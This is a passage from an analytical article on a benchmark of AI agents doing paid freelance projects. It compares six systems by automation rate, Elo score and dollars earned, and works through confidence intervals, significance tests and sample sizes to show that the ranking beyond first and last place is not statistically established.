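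OpenAI gave the product a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal, and connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub. TechTarget also lists image generation among its tools and says OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it which tool to choose. The launch announcement lists no speech or video generator.

The terminal had restricted internet access for security reasons. At launch it could download images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, but little else. That would have made it hard to install software, such as a 3D modelling program, during a project.

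OpenAI had also designed the product for a different kind of work. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the agent's output was as good as or better than human professionals' in roughly half the cases on an internal test of knowledge work, which included competitive analyses and financial schedules. The same product passed only three projects on the RLI, which includes video, 3D and design work.

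It may also have been affected more than the others by having to work alone. OpenAI described it as a collaborative agent that could ask for details when it needed them and that users could interrupt and steer. The researchers' prompt did not allow questions, and each system had one attempt. These conditions applied to all six systems, but they removed the collaboration that OpenAI had presented as a strength of its product.

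### Whether the products beat the models

As a group, the two finished products did only slightly better than the four models run in a general-purpose scaffold. Manus came first, but the other product came fifth. The products passed nine projects in 480 attempts (1.9%), and the models passed 16 in 960 (1.7%). That is an average of 4.5 projects per product and 4 per model. Using GPT-5's computer-use result instead lowers the models' average to 3.5.

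A difference of half a project or one project isn't evidence of a general advantage, and two products would be too few to establish one anyway. Asking why Manus in particular came first is more useful.

Access to built-in media tools can't fully explain Manus's lead, although the tools clearly helped with some projects. Manus's Halloween ads, for example, depended on image generation. Grok 4 and Gemini could also generate images, speech and video, but they finished one and four passes behind Manus. Sonnet 4.5 apparently had no media tools and tied with Grok 4. Only GPT-5's results point the other way, since it did better in the setup with media tools. Manus may also have made better use of its tools.

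Planning and checking are more promising explanations, because so many failures involved missing files, cut-off videos or mistakes that a second look would have caught. Manus's to-do list directly addresses incomplete work. However, Ji's evidence comes from building the product, and his post has no measurements with and without the list. The RLI researchers didn't publish the steps each system took, so readers can't compare how often Manus and the other systems checked their work. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to check its work, and it came second, which fits the idea but doesn't test it.

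Manus could also combine models. Zhang told his audience that a company without its own model can always pick the best one for the task. This would help if, say, Claude was stronger at code and Gemini at understanding images. The four models in the ranking could not use other models, apart from the media generators. This sets Manus apart from the rest, but again there is no run of Manus with only one model for comparison.

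Vendor tuning explains less than one might expect, since both companies had worked hard on their products. OpenAI trained a model to use its tools, while Butterfly Effect kept rewriting the software around models it couldn't change. If tuning in general were decisive, ChatGPT agent should have ranked higher than fifth, unless its older model or its focus on office work held it back.

Manus was only one pass ahead of Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A second run of the same system might easily have produced one more or one fewer pass, so luck alone may explain the lead.

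The data are enough to reject the idea that Manus had a better model of its own, and they cast serious doubt on a general advantage for products. They can't separate the effects of media tools, planning, combining models and chance. To do that, the researchers would have needed to run Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands and compare them with Manus, or persuade Butterfly Effect to switch off Manus's features one at a time. Either way, they would also have needed to repeat each run several times.

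### Whether the first runs understated the models

Brand and Burnham think the first runs probably didn't show everything the models could do. They have three complaints besides the one-hour limit.

In the first runs, little of the relevant software was already installed. A model that needed a 3D program had to find one, install it and get it working before it could start on the client's job, and the time this took counted toward the hour.

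The computer-use machine also ran Linux, which standard professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 (engineering design software) don't support. The model had to use free programs like GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable. Many of the professionals presumably had access to the standard programs.

Their objection to OpenHands is almost the opposite. It supplied media tools, but the prompt pushed models towards them so strongly that Veo's weaknesses showed up in the models' work. Veo was bad at rendering text, for example, and the tree-care client wanted a video with bold lettering. A model that relied on Veo for that project would have had trouble with the lettering however well it had planned the scenes, while a model that wrote the animation in code could at least have spelled the words correctly.

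These objections are good reasons not to treat the October scores as the best the four models could do. They explain Manus's lead less convincingly, because Manus had some of the same limitations. Zhang said in July that it ran on a virtual Linux machine and that Windows support was planned, so it couldn't run Photoshop either. It had probably also begun to rely on Veo for video. It may not have had the hour limit or the bare, error-prone machine, but those affected Sonnet 4.5 more clearly than Grok 4.

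The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it had since greatly improved its scaffolds, installing more software and allowing much more time. Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, ran with those changes and still passed only nine projects (3.75%), four more than Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gain must be due to the newer model, so Sonnet 4.5 probably missed a few passes at most because of the poor setup. A few more passes would barely change the study's main finding that AI systems failed almost everything, but two would have been enough to put Sonnet 4.5 first.

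Mazeika and colleagues expected closer integration to improve results, writing that "more vertical integration of model scaffolds will yield stronger performance". In business, vertical integration usually means that one company owns several stages of production. By that definition, ChatGPT agent was the most integrated system in the ranking, since OpenAI made the model, the tools and the software connecting them, but it came fifth. Manus, which came first, was the least integrated because its maker rented its models from other companies.

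The prediction makes more sense if integration means a close fit between a model and its scaffold, whoever owns them. Butterfly Effect achieved that fit without owning a model. According to ZenML, its team tested every available model before the launch and found that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working through a long task, while the others stopped after one to three steps and gave a final answer. The team then built its software around models that could keep going. Sonnet 4.5's special instructions were a small step in the same direction, and GPT-5's two results show how much the fit might matter. A direct test would run the same model in a general-purpose scaffold and in software that its maker had built for it. The October study didn't do this for any of the four models.

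## What a gap of one to four projects can show

Scale Labs notes alongside the leaderboard that there is "no confidence interval for Automation Rate." A confidence interval is a range around a measured score that allows for chance. Without one, readers can't tell whether Manus's 2.5% and Grok 4's 2.1% differ by more than chance would explain. Mazeika and colleagues published intervals for the Elo scores, a separate rating based on head-to-head comparisons, but not for the automation rates that decide the ranking.

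The intervals, tests and sample sizes below were calculated from the pass counts and were not published by the researchers.

### A range for each score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Manus's true pass rate across the whole pool of such freelance jobs is unknown. On another 240 projects from that pool, it might have passed four, or nine. The interval contains the true rates that fit reasonably well with the six projects it passed.

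If Manus's true rate were 5.3%, it would pass about 13 projects in an average sample, so a result as low as six would be very unlikely. At 1.2% it would pass about three, and a result as high as six would be very unlikely. The Wilson method, a standard one for percentages, finds these limits with the formula below, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of projects, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

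limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Manus, p is 0.025 and n is 240. That gives (0.0330 ± 0.0213) / 1.016, or about 1.2% and 5.3%.

| System | Passes | Automation rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.6% to 4.2% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 3.6% |
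| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% |

A more familiar method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For Gemini, this gives −0.3% to 2.0%, but a pass rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the method also makes intervals too narrow on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumption about how likely each pass rate is before seeing the results.

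The 95% refers to how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many studies. It doesn't mean that Manus's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 1.2% and 5.3%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that interpretation among the common misreadings.

### Why overlapping ranges don't settle it

All six intervals overlap, and each includes a true rate of 2%. But overlap is a poor test of whether the systems differ. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that a formal test will find a difference if two 95% intervals don't overlap, and may still find one if they do.

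Suppose one system had passed 14 projects and another four. Their intervals, 3.5% to 9.6% and 0.6% to 4.2%, would overlap, but a standard test would give only about a 2% chance of so large a gap between equally good systems. Each interval allows for luck in one system's score. For the gap to be an accident, one system would have to be lucky and the other unlucky, which is less likely than either happening alone.

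Separate intervals also don't account for all six systems being given the same projects. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams. A gap between two students' marks means more if they took the same exam than if they took it in different years, when one could have had easier questions. A paired test uses this by comparing the systems project by project. On a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable gap between two typical models from 11 percentage points to 8.

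### First place against last

The simplest paired test is the sign test. It counts only the projects that one system passed and the other failed, because projects that both passed or both failed don't show which system is better. If Manus and Gemini were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that passed each counted project.

The researchers haven't published which projects each system passed. Gemini passed only two, and Manus may have passed neither, one or both of those.

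| Projects both passed | Only Manus passed | Only Gemini passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good. In the last row, four tosses have 16 possible outcomes, and two of them are completely one-sided (all Manus or all Gemini), so p is 2/16, or 0.125. In the first row, 74 of the 256 outcomes of eight tosses are at least as uneven as 6 to 2, so p is 0.29. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. No possible overlap gives a p that low, so the missing project-level data could not make the gap between first and last place significant.

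Other versions of the test are less strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour one called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For the 4 to 0 split it gives 0.0625, which is still not significant. A version for large samples gives 0.046, which would count as significant, but it approximates the coin tosses with a bell curve. That approximation is plainly wrong for four cases, since four fair coins all land the same way 12.5% of the time, not 4.6%. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a study that compares text classifiers, avoids it when fewer than 20 cases differ.

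The result is even clearer for neighbouring places. Manus passed one more project than Grok 4, and the sign test gives p = 1 however many projects both systems passed, because a difference of one is the most even split possible for an odd number of coin tosses.

### All six together

Comparing first with last also makes the ranking look more reliable than it is, because it picks the widest of 15 gaps after seeing the results. The more pairs one compares, the more likely it is that at least one will show a large gap by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this in a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, even though MMLU is far larger than the RLI.

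A single test of all six systems avoids the problem. Suppose they were equally good and chance alone shared out the 25 passes. Each would get 25/6, or 4.17, on average. For each system, take the difference between its actual count and 4.17, square it and divide by 4.17. The six results add up to a chi-square of about 2.6:

(1.83² + 0.83² + 0.83² + 0.17² + 1.17² + 2.17²) / 4.17 ≈ 2.6

By chance alone, the statistic would average about 5, the number of counts that can vary freely once the total is fixed at 25 (the degrees of freedom). The p-value is about 0.75, so six equally good systems would produce a spread at least this wide about three times in four. The best and worst of them would typically be about five projects apart, compared with four for Manus and Gemini.

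This test assumes that one system's success on a project doesn't make another's more likely, which is doubtful because some projects are probably easier for all of them. If the systems mostly passed the same easy projects, their counts would tend to stay close together, and a gap of four would be harder to explain by chance. At the extreme, each system would have passed only projects that every higher-ranked system also passed. Cochran's Q, which extends the paired test to more than two systems, would then give a p-value of 0.03.

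The published prices rule that case out. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each passed five projects, but Mazeika and colleagues value Grok's at $858 and Sonnet's at $1,280, so they weren't the same five. GPT-5's four were worth $1,180, more than Grok's five, so GPT-5 must have passed at least one project that Grok failed. Given both facts, even the greatest possible overlap in passed projects gives a p-value of about 0.06. The project-level results could therefore make the ranking look more meaningful than 0.75 suggests, but not statistically significant.

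### How many projects it would take

A larger benchmark could separate the systems if they really differ. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. If the systems' true rates are p₁ and p₂, and each faces its own sample of projects, the number needed per system is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

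The 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05 and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true rates were the published ones, detecting the difference between Manus and Gemini would take about 920 projects per system, nearly four times as many as the RLI has. With 240 projects, the chance of detecting it would be about 30%.

Telling first place from second would take about 20,000 projects, because that gap is a quarter as wide as the gap between first and last, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. At 11.4 minutes per evaluation and at least two evaluations per deliverable, grading one system's work on that many projects would take about 7,600 hours.

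Pairing would reduce these numbers, depending on how much the passes overlap. If Manus also passed everything that the lower-ranked system did, roughly 460 projects would be enough to distinguish first from last, and 1,900 to distinguish first from second. Even the smaller number is nearly twice as many projects as the researchers used. Such requirements aren't unusual. In an example with more typical scores, Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a gap of three percentage points, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

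### Where the chance comes from

Part of the luck is in which projects the researchers happened to collect. A few more advertisements and fewer floor plans might have helped one system more than another. This matters to someone choosing a system for other freelance work, but not to someone who cares only about these 240 projects. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions like them. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range.

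Luck also affects the work itself, because an AI system can succeed at a job once and fail it the next time. The researchers report no repeat runs, so nobody knows how much the RLI scores would change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect for coding agents by running each one ten times on the same 500 software repairs. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the models to choose their most likely output every time didn't remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different approaches. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% of them in every one of five attempts.

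The RLI scores are too close to zero to vary by that many points. If luck affects each project independently, a system that passes six projects on average would typically land within about 2.4 projects of six in any one run, and closer if it passes some projects every time. The two-project gap between Manus and GPT-5 is smaller than that upper limit.

Sources disagree somewhat about how well statistics can make up for the missing repeats. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing such systems, warns that even a small p-value from comparing two single runs may show that the runs differed without showing that the systems do. By Wang's analysis, an interval from a single run accounts for chance both in which projects were chosen and in how each attempt went, provided that chance affects each project independently. Both points apply to the RLI, because the Wilson intervals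 allow for chance that varies from project to project but not for anything that affected a whole run, such as a fault in the computer-use machine or the version of Manus available in June.

Grading mistakes are a third source of uncertainty that the intervals leave out. The researchers' recheck could not rule out that graders wrongly failed up to 5.8% of deliverables. Even at 1%, each system would lose 2.4 passes on average, and that loss would typically vary by about 1.5 between systems.

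The intervals in the table are more likely to be too narrow than too wide, because simple intervals often leave out some sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. That figure may not apply to the RLI, which relied on human graders.

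### No proof of equality either

These tests don't show that the six systems were equally good. A test can miss a real difference if the sample is too small, and 240 projects is too few to detect differences of this size.

Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of −0.9 to +4.6 percentage points for Manus's lead over Gemini. Gemini could be slightly better, or Manus could be better by the equivalent of 11 projects in 240. To show that two systems are equal for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference doesn't matter, say one percentage point, and then find that the whole interval fits inside that limit. The interval for Manus and Gemini is far too wide to fit inside a one-point limit.

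The Bayesian approach that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a more direct answer. If every true rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, and the two systems' results are independent, there is about a 91% chance that Manus's true rate is higher than Gemini's. For Manus and Grok 4, the figure is about 61%, not much above 50%. The 91% is probably too high, because the calculation doesn't account for these two being chosen as the best and worst of six. It is still reasonable to think Manus is probably better than Gemini, but the study doesn't establish it.

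Manus's six passes are good evidence that it could do those six jobs, but not that it would pass more of the next 240 than Grok 4. One could argue that even a handful of passes should count for more here, because nobody produces an acceptable advertisement by guessing, as one might with a multiple-choice answer. Wang accepts a version of this argument for a first success. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would complain that the sample was only one. But once several systems have had some successes, comparing them takes the usual statistics.

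### Why the low scores are more certain than the order

The same counts are strong evidence that all six systems failed at nearly all of this work. The highest upper limit in the table is 5.3%, for Manus. If Manus could do one such project in ten, it would pass 24 out of 240 on average, and its chance of passing six or fewer would be less than one in 100,000.

Grading mistakes don't change this conclusion much. Adding the full 5.8% that the recheck leaves open to Manus's upper limit gives about 11%, and a system at that level would still fail almost nine projects in ten. A lucky or unlucky run would move the score by a few projects, but Manus would have needed 114 more passes to reach half. The conclusion applies only to projects like those in the sample and to the systems as the researchers ran them.

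The order does, since two more passes would have put Grok 4 first.

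## The order by head-to-head comparison and by money earned

Of the 1,440 attempts in the ranking, 1,415 failed. The automation rate counts every failure the same, whether the system submitted an empty folder or a nearly acceptable animation. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculated an Elo score, which compares the systems' work directly, including failed attempts. They also added up what the professionals had been paid for the projects each system passed. Manus ranks first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last on both measures, but the order of the four systems between them changes.

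### How the Elo scores work

Elo ratings come from chess, where they turn each player's wins and losses into a number. In the RLI, a game is a project that two AI systems have attempted. An evaluator sees both AI deliverables alongside the professional's and judges which AI deliverable is closer to what a reasonable client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. The evaluator can answer "equal" to either question.

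The judgment of acceptability decides each comparison unless both deliverables passed, in which case quality decides it. There were only 25 passes, so two systems can rarely have passed the same project, and the Elo scores almost entirely rank failed work. On the earbuds project, for example, a head-to-head comparison can credit GPT-5 for its poor 3D model because Manus built none.

Two evaluators judged each game, and a third broke ties between them. If each system got one vote and the remaining evaluator saw no difference, the game was a draw. The researchers averaged the results for each pair of systems, counting a draw as half a win. For example, if one system won 12 of 25 games, lost 6 and drew 7, its average would be (12 + 3.5) / 25, or 62%.

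The researchers chose the projects and pairs of systems at random and shuffled the order of the two deliverables. They compared each pair on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25, about a tenth of the benchmark. They also counted the pass-or-fail grades as games between each system and the human professionals.

A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, turns these averages into scores. It gives each system a single strength and assumes that the odds of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

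odds = 10^(difference / 400)

The researchers fixed the human professionals' score at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher scorer. They fitted the scores so that the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible across all the pairs. Two systems compared with each other only ten times can therefore still get fairly reliable scores from their comparisons with the others. Giving each system a single score is a simplification, because a system could be good at logos and bad at floor plans.

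### The order by Elo

The table includes both GPT-5 runs, one in the command-line setup (CLI), which counts for the ranking, and one in the computer-use setup (CUA). The last column gives the formula's result for each system's distance from Manus.

| System | Elo score | How often evaluators should prefer Manus's work |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | – |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 56% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 58% |
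| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 60% |
| GPT-5 (CLI) | 436 | 60% |
| GPT-5 (CUA) | 431 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 64% |

Manus is 98 Elo points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives odds of 10^(98/400), or about 1.76 to 1, that its deliverable would be judged the better of the two. This is a 64% chance. Its 41-point lead over Grok 4 gives odds of about 1.27 to 1, or 56%. Manus passed three times as many projects as Gemini, but in a direct comparison Gemini's deliverable would be judged better more than a third of the time.

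ChatGPT agent gains most from this measure, rising from fifth by automation rate, with three passes, to third by Elo. Sonnet 4.5 drops from a tie for second to fourth. A system can rise this way if its work is usually somewhat better than its rivals' but seldom good enough to accept. The differences are tiny, though. The 13-point gap between ChatGPT agent and Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to a preference of 52% to 48%.

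Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-5 did better in OpenHands than in its other setup, by Elo as well as by passes. But the Elo difference is only five points, a preference of about 51% to 49%. Across all its work, including the failures, GPT-5 did almost equally well in both setups, and it ranks between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with either one.

### How reliable the scores are

Two evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. With three equally likely answers, they would agree 33% of the time by chance, so the kappa is about 0.35, which is modest. But these comparisons are harder than deciding whether a client would accept clearly incomplete work, such as a video that stops after eight seconds.

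Mazeika and colleagues stress that evaluators preferred opposite deliverables only 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37% of cases, one evaluator had a preference and the other saw no difference. The low rate of conflict is encouraging, but its significance depends on how often evaluators answered "equal", which the researchers don't report. If 60% of answers were "equal" and the rest were split evenly, evaluators answering at random would contradict each other only 8% of the time.

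Evaluators knew which deliverable was the AI's when they gave the pass-or-fail grades, so a general prejudice against AI work could have lowered those grades. Such a prejudice shouldn't favour either system in a head-to-head comparison, because both deliverables come from AI.

The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the Elo scores by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled the projects 100 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. They show the intervals in a chart but don't list the limits. With only 100 samples, each limit is imprecise because it depends on the two or three most extreme results.

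The size of the study gives a rough idea of which gaps are larger than chance would explain. Suppose each pair among the seven runs met on 25 projects, the systems were evenly matched and there were no draws. The standard error of the gap between two scores would then be:

√(2 / (7 × 25 × 0.25)) × 400 / ln 10 ≈ 37 points

A 95% margin would be about 73 points either way, or about 59 points if a third of the games were draws, because draws make the results less variable.

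By this estimate, Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini is larger than chance would easily explain. Its lead of about 73 points over GPT-5 is borderline, and its leads over ChatGPT agent and Grok 4 are too small to rule out chance. The four systems in the middle can't be told apart. Even the gap between Manus and Gemini becomes borderline after correcting for the fact that it is the widest of the 15 gaps between pairs of systems. It is still better evidence than the automation rate, because it is based on several hundred comparisons instead of eight passes.

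### Whether newer models ranked higher

The six scores don't support either of two published claims that newer models do better. Mazeika and colleagues write that the Elo rankings "generally reflect that newer frontier models achieve higher performance than older ones." Scale Labs made the stronger claim on its leaderboard page of 30 October 2025 that newer models "consistently rank higher".

In order of release, the scores are 509 for Manus (March), 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 468 for Grok 4 (early July), 454 for ChatGPT agent (mid-July), 436 for GPT-5 (August) and 441 for Sonnet 4.5 (September). Of the 15 possible pairs of systems, the newer one scores higher in five and lower in ten.

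Manus is the hardest system to place by date, because its maker kept changing the software and the models inside it. Most of its deliverables were from June, so one could count it as slightly newer than Gemini. On that count, the newer system did better in six of the 15 pairs. Without Manus, the newer system did better in five of ten, and four of those five were wins over Gemini. Among the four systems released from July onwards, the newer one did better in only one of six pairs, when Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by five points.

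OpenAI is the only company with two systems in the ranking, and its older one, ChatGPT agent, scored higher than GPT-5. Newer systems didn't do better overall by automation rate either. Across the 15 possible pairs of systems, the newer one passed more projects in seven pairs, fewer in seven, and the same number in one.

The October scores were not evidence that newer systems had improved, and a seven-month span that mixes products and models is a poor test of progress. The Center for AI Safety reports that the best automation rate has since risen to 15.8%, so newer systems have improved over a longer period.

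### A mismatch with the automation rate

The researchers also describe the Elo score and the automation rate as "fully compatible". They define the automation rate as the chance that a system wins or ties against the human professional, so it should be possible to calculate a system's automation rate from the distance between its Elo score and 1,000.

Manus's Elo score is 491 points below the professionals' score. The odds against it are therefore 10^(491/400), or about 16.9 to 1, so it should win 5.6% of the time, which would mean passing 13 projects. It passed six, an automation rate of 2.5%.

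The other systems' Elo scores also imply higher automation rates than the published ones. Grok 4's score implies 4.5%, compared with the published 2.1%, and Gemini's implies 3.3%, compared with 0.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the implied rates for Manus, ChatGPT agent and Gemini all lie above the 95% intervals for their automation rates. Ties don't explain them either. If a deliverable as good as the professional's counts as a draw, and so as half a win, the expected result against humans should be lower than the automation rate.

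An automation rate can also be converted to an Elo score. A rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 364, and 0.83% to about 170. The published Elo scores therefore put the systems closer to the professionals, and to one another, than the automation rates do. Mazeika and colleagues do not mention this mismatch.

The automation rate is a better guide than the Elo scores to how often Manus matched a professional, because it counts this directly. Only differences between Elo scores have meaning, so Manus's 509 against the professionals' 1,000 doesn't mean it did half as well, and even the difference overstates how often it matched them. The Elo scores are more useful for comparing the AI systems with each other, which was the purpose of the head-to-head games.

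### Dollars earned

A system "earns" the price that the human professional reported for each project it passes. No money changed hands.

| System | Passes | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.19% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.89% | $256 |
| GPT-5 (CLI) | 4 | $1,180 | 0.82% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.60% | $172 |
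| GPT-5 (CUA) | 2 | $858 | 0.60% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.36% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.15% | $105 |

Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. Its six passes are too few to show that it could do only the cheap jobs. A few very expensive projects raise the average price to $632.60, and most random selections of six would include none of them. If prices follow the roughly log-normal pattern that the researchers describe, six projects picked at random would be worth less than the $1,720 Manus earned about three times in ten. The systems' low combined earnings are somewhat better evidence that they mostly passed cheaper projects.

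A single project can change this order considerably. Grok 4 earned $422 less than Sonnet 4.5, so one more project at the average price would have moved it from fourth place to second. One more project at that price would also have moved Gemini from last place to fifth, ahead of ChatGPT agent. A system that passed only the $22,500 project would have had an automation rate of 0.4%, but it would have earned 13 times as much as Manus and nearly four times as much as all six ranked systems combined.

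The researchers also leave out the 5% of projects without a known price, so a pass on one of them adds nothing to a system's earnings. At that rate, about one of the 25 passes would fall in this group. A single missing price could change Gemini's $210 total substantially.

Oddly, Grok 4 and the computer-use run of GPT-5 have exactly the same total earnings, although Grok passed five projects and GPT-5 two. This could be a coincidence, or one of the figures could be a copying error. The paper doesn't comment on it. If Grok's figure is wrong, its fourth place by earnings may be wrong too.

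The paper and Scale AI's announcement put Manus's earnings at $1,720, but WIRED reported $1,810, and Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* repeated WIRED's figure. Nobody has published an explanation for the $90 difference. The paper's figure is safer to use, but Manus ranks first by a wide margin with either.

### Autoflation and how much the passes overlapped

Mazeika and colleagues also asked how much cheaper all the projects together would become if a buyer could use AI wherever it succeeded. They call this "autoflation", by analogy with the price indices that track what a fixed basket of goods costs over time. For each project, they take the cheapest method that produced acceptable work, which is either the professional or one of the AI systems:

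autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total cost using professionals)

An AI system that fails a project is assigned an infinite cost for it, so it can never be the cheapest option. Suppose there are three projects, priced at $100, $200 and $700, and two AI systems pass only the $100 project, one for $2 and the other for $3. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $902, so autoflation is 9.8%. The second system's pass doesn't change the result because the first system did the same project for less.

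Mazeika and colleagues show the result only in a chart. Neurohive, a technology site, reads the chart as a 4% reduction by October 2025, which would save about $5,760.

Autoflation, unlike the other measures, reflects how often the systems passed the same projects. It would be little more than Manus's own 1.2% if they had all passed the same few, and close to the sum of their earnings if no two had passed the same project, since an AI attempt cost only a few dollars. Together, the six ranked systems earned $5,768, or 4.0% of the total. Including GPT-5's computer-use run raises that to $6,626, or 4.6%.

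An autoflation of 4% is therefore close to the maximum. Even if the true value were 3.5% and the chart included all seven runs, duplicates would account for at most a quarter of the combined earnings, so the systems must have passed mostly different projects, at least by value. Several could still have passed the same $50 job, because that would barely affect the total.

The systems passed almost none of the same projects, which is what chance alone would produce. If the 25 passes had fallen on the 240 projects at random, the expected number of shared projects would be only about one, counted across all 15 pairs of systems. The lack of overlap is still surprising, since one would expect a few easy projects that most of the systems could do. The systems may have had different strengths, or each may have been able to do many of these projects occasionally and happened to succeed on different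 ones. Repeat runs would distinguish these explanations, because a system with a particular strength would pass the same projects again.

The lack of overlap also means that the p-value of about 0.75 from the test of all six automation rates together is closer to the truth than the much lower values that heavy overlap would have given.

Autoflation overstates savings because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and a buyer can't know beforehand which system will succeed at which job. At an average of $2.34 each, all 1,440 attempts would cost about $3,370, more than half of the $5,760 saved. Checking every deliverable to find the few acceptable ones would then take more than 270 hours, at the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes each.

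Scale Labs lists a similar-sounding but different measure called "cost savings." For each AI system separately, it averages the percentage saved on every project, counting failures as 0%. A cheap project counts as much as an expensive one. Because the AI work cost so little, a pass usually saves nearly the whole price, so a system's cost savings should be only slightly lower than its automation rate.

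### The three orders side by side

| System | Place by automation rate | Place by Elo score | Place by dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 2 (tie) | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 (tie) | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (CLI) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT agent | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The order of the middle four systems depends on the measure. Grok 4 and ChatGPT agent are both ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by Elo, but behind them by dollars earned. Grok 4 can rank above, below or level with Sonnet 4.5, depending on which measure a reader uses.

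First and last place look much more secure, although the three rankings that agree on them aren't independent. Dollars earned adds up the prices of the same passes that the automation rate counts, so a system with six passes will usually beat one with two. If evaluators passed a deliverable by mistake and the recheck missed it, the mistake raised both numbers. Three separate studies that each put six equal systems in a random order would have a 1 in 900 chance of agreeing on both first and last place, but this overlap makes agreement more likely here.

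The Elo score is more independent, because evaluators made new judgments, mostly about work that had failed. Manus leads and Gemini trails on Elo too, which is evidence that their pass results weren't just luck. But the Elo calculation also includes the pass-or-fail grades, and the evaluators judged the same deliverables. If Manus had an unusually good run in June, or a software fault spoiled some of Gemini's files, all three measures would reflect it.

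## Whether the order held in later runs and other tests

Manus held first place for only a few months. The researchers tested newer systems on the same 240 projects, and by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with ten passes, compared with six for Manus. Scores have since risen much further.

The table gives the later results. As in the October ranking, the passes are calculated from the percentages. The first ten results come from Scale Labs, and the last four come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released on 9 November 2026.

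| System | Published | Automation rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before July 2026 | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | Before July 2026 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium setting | Before July 2026 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.5 | Before July 2026 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Before July 2026 | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before July 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
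| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
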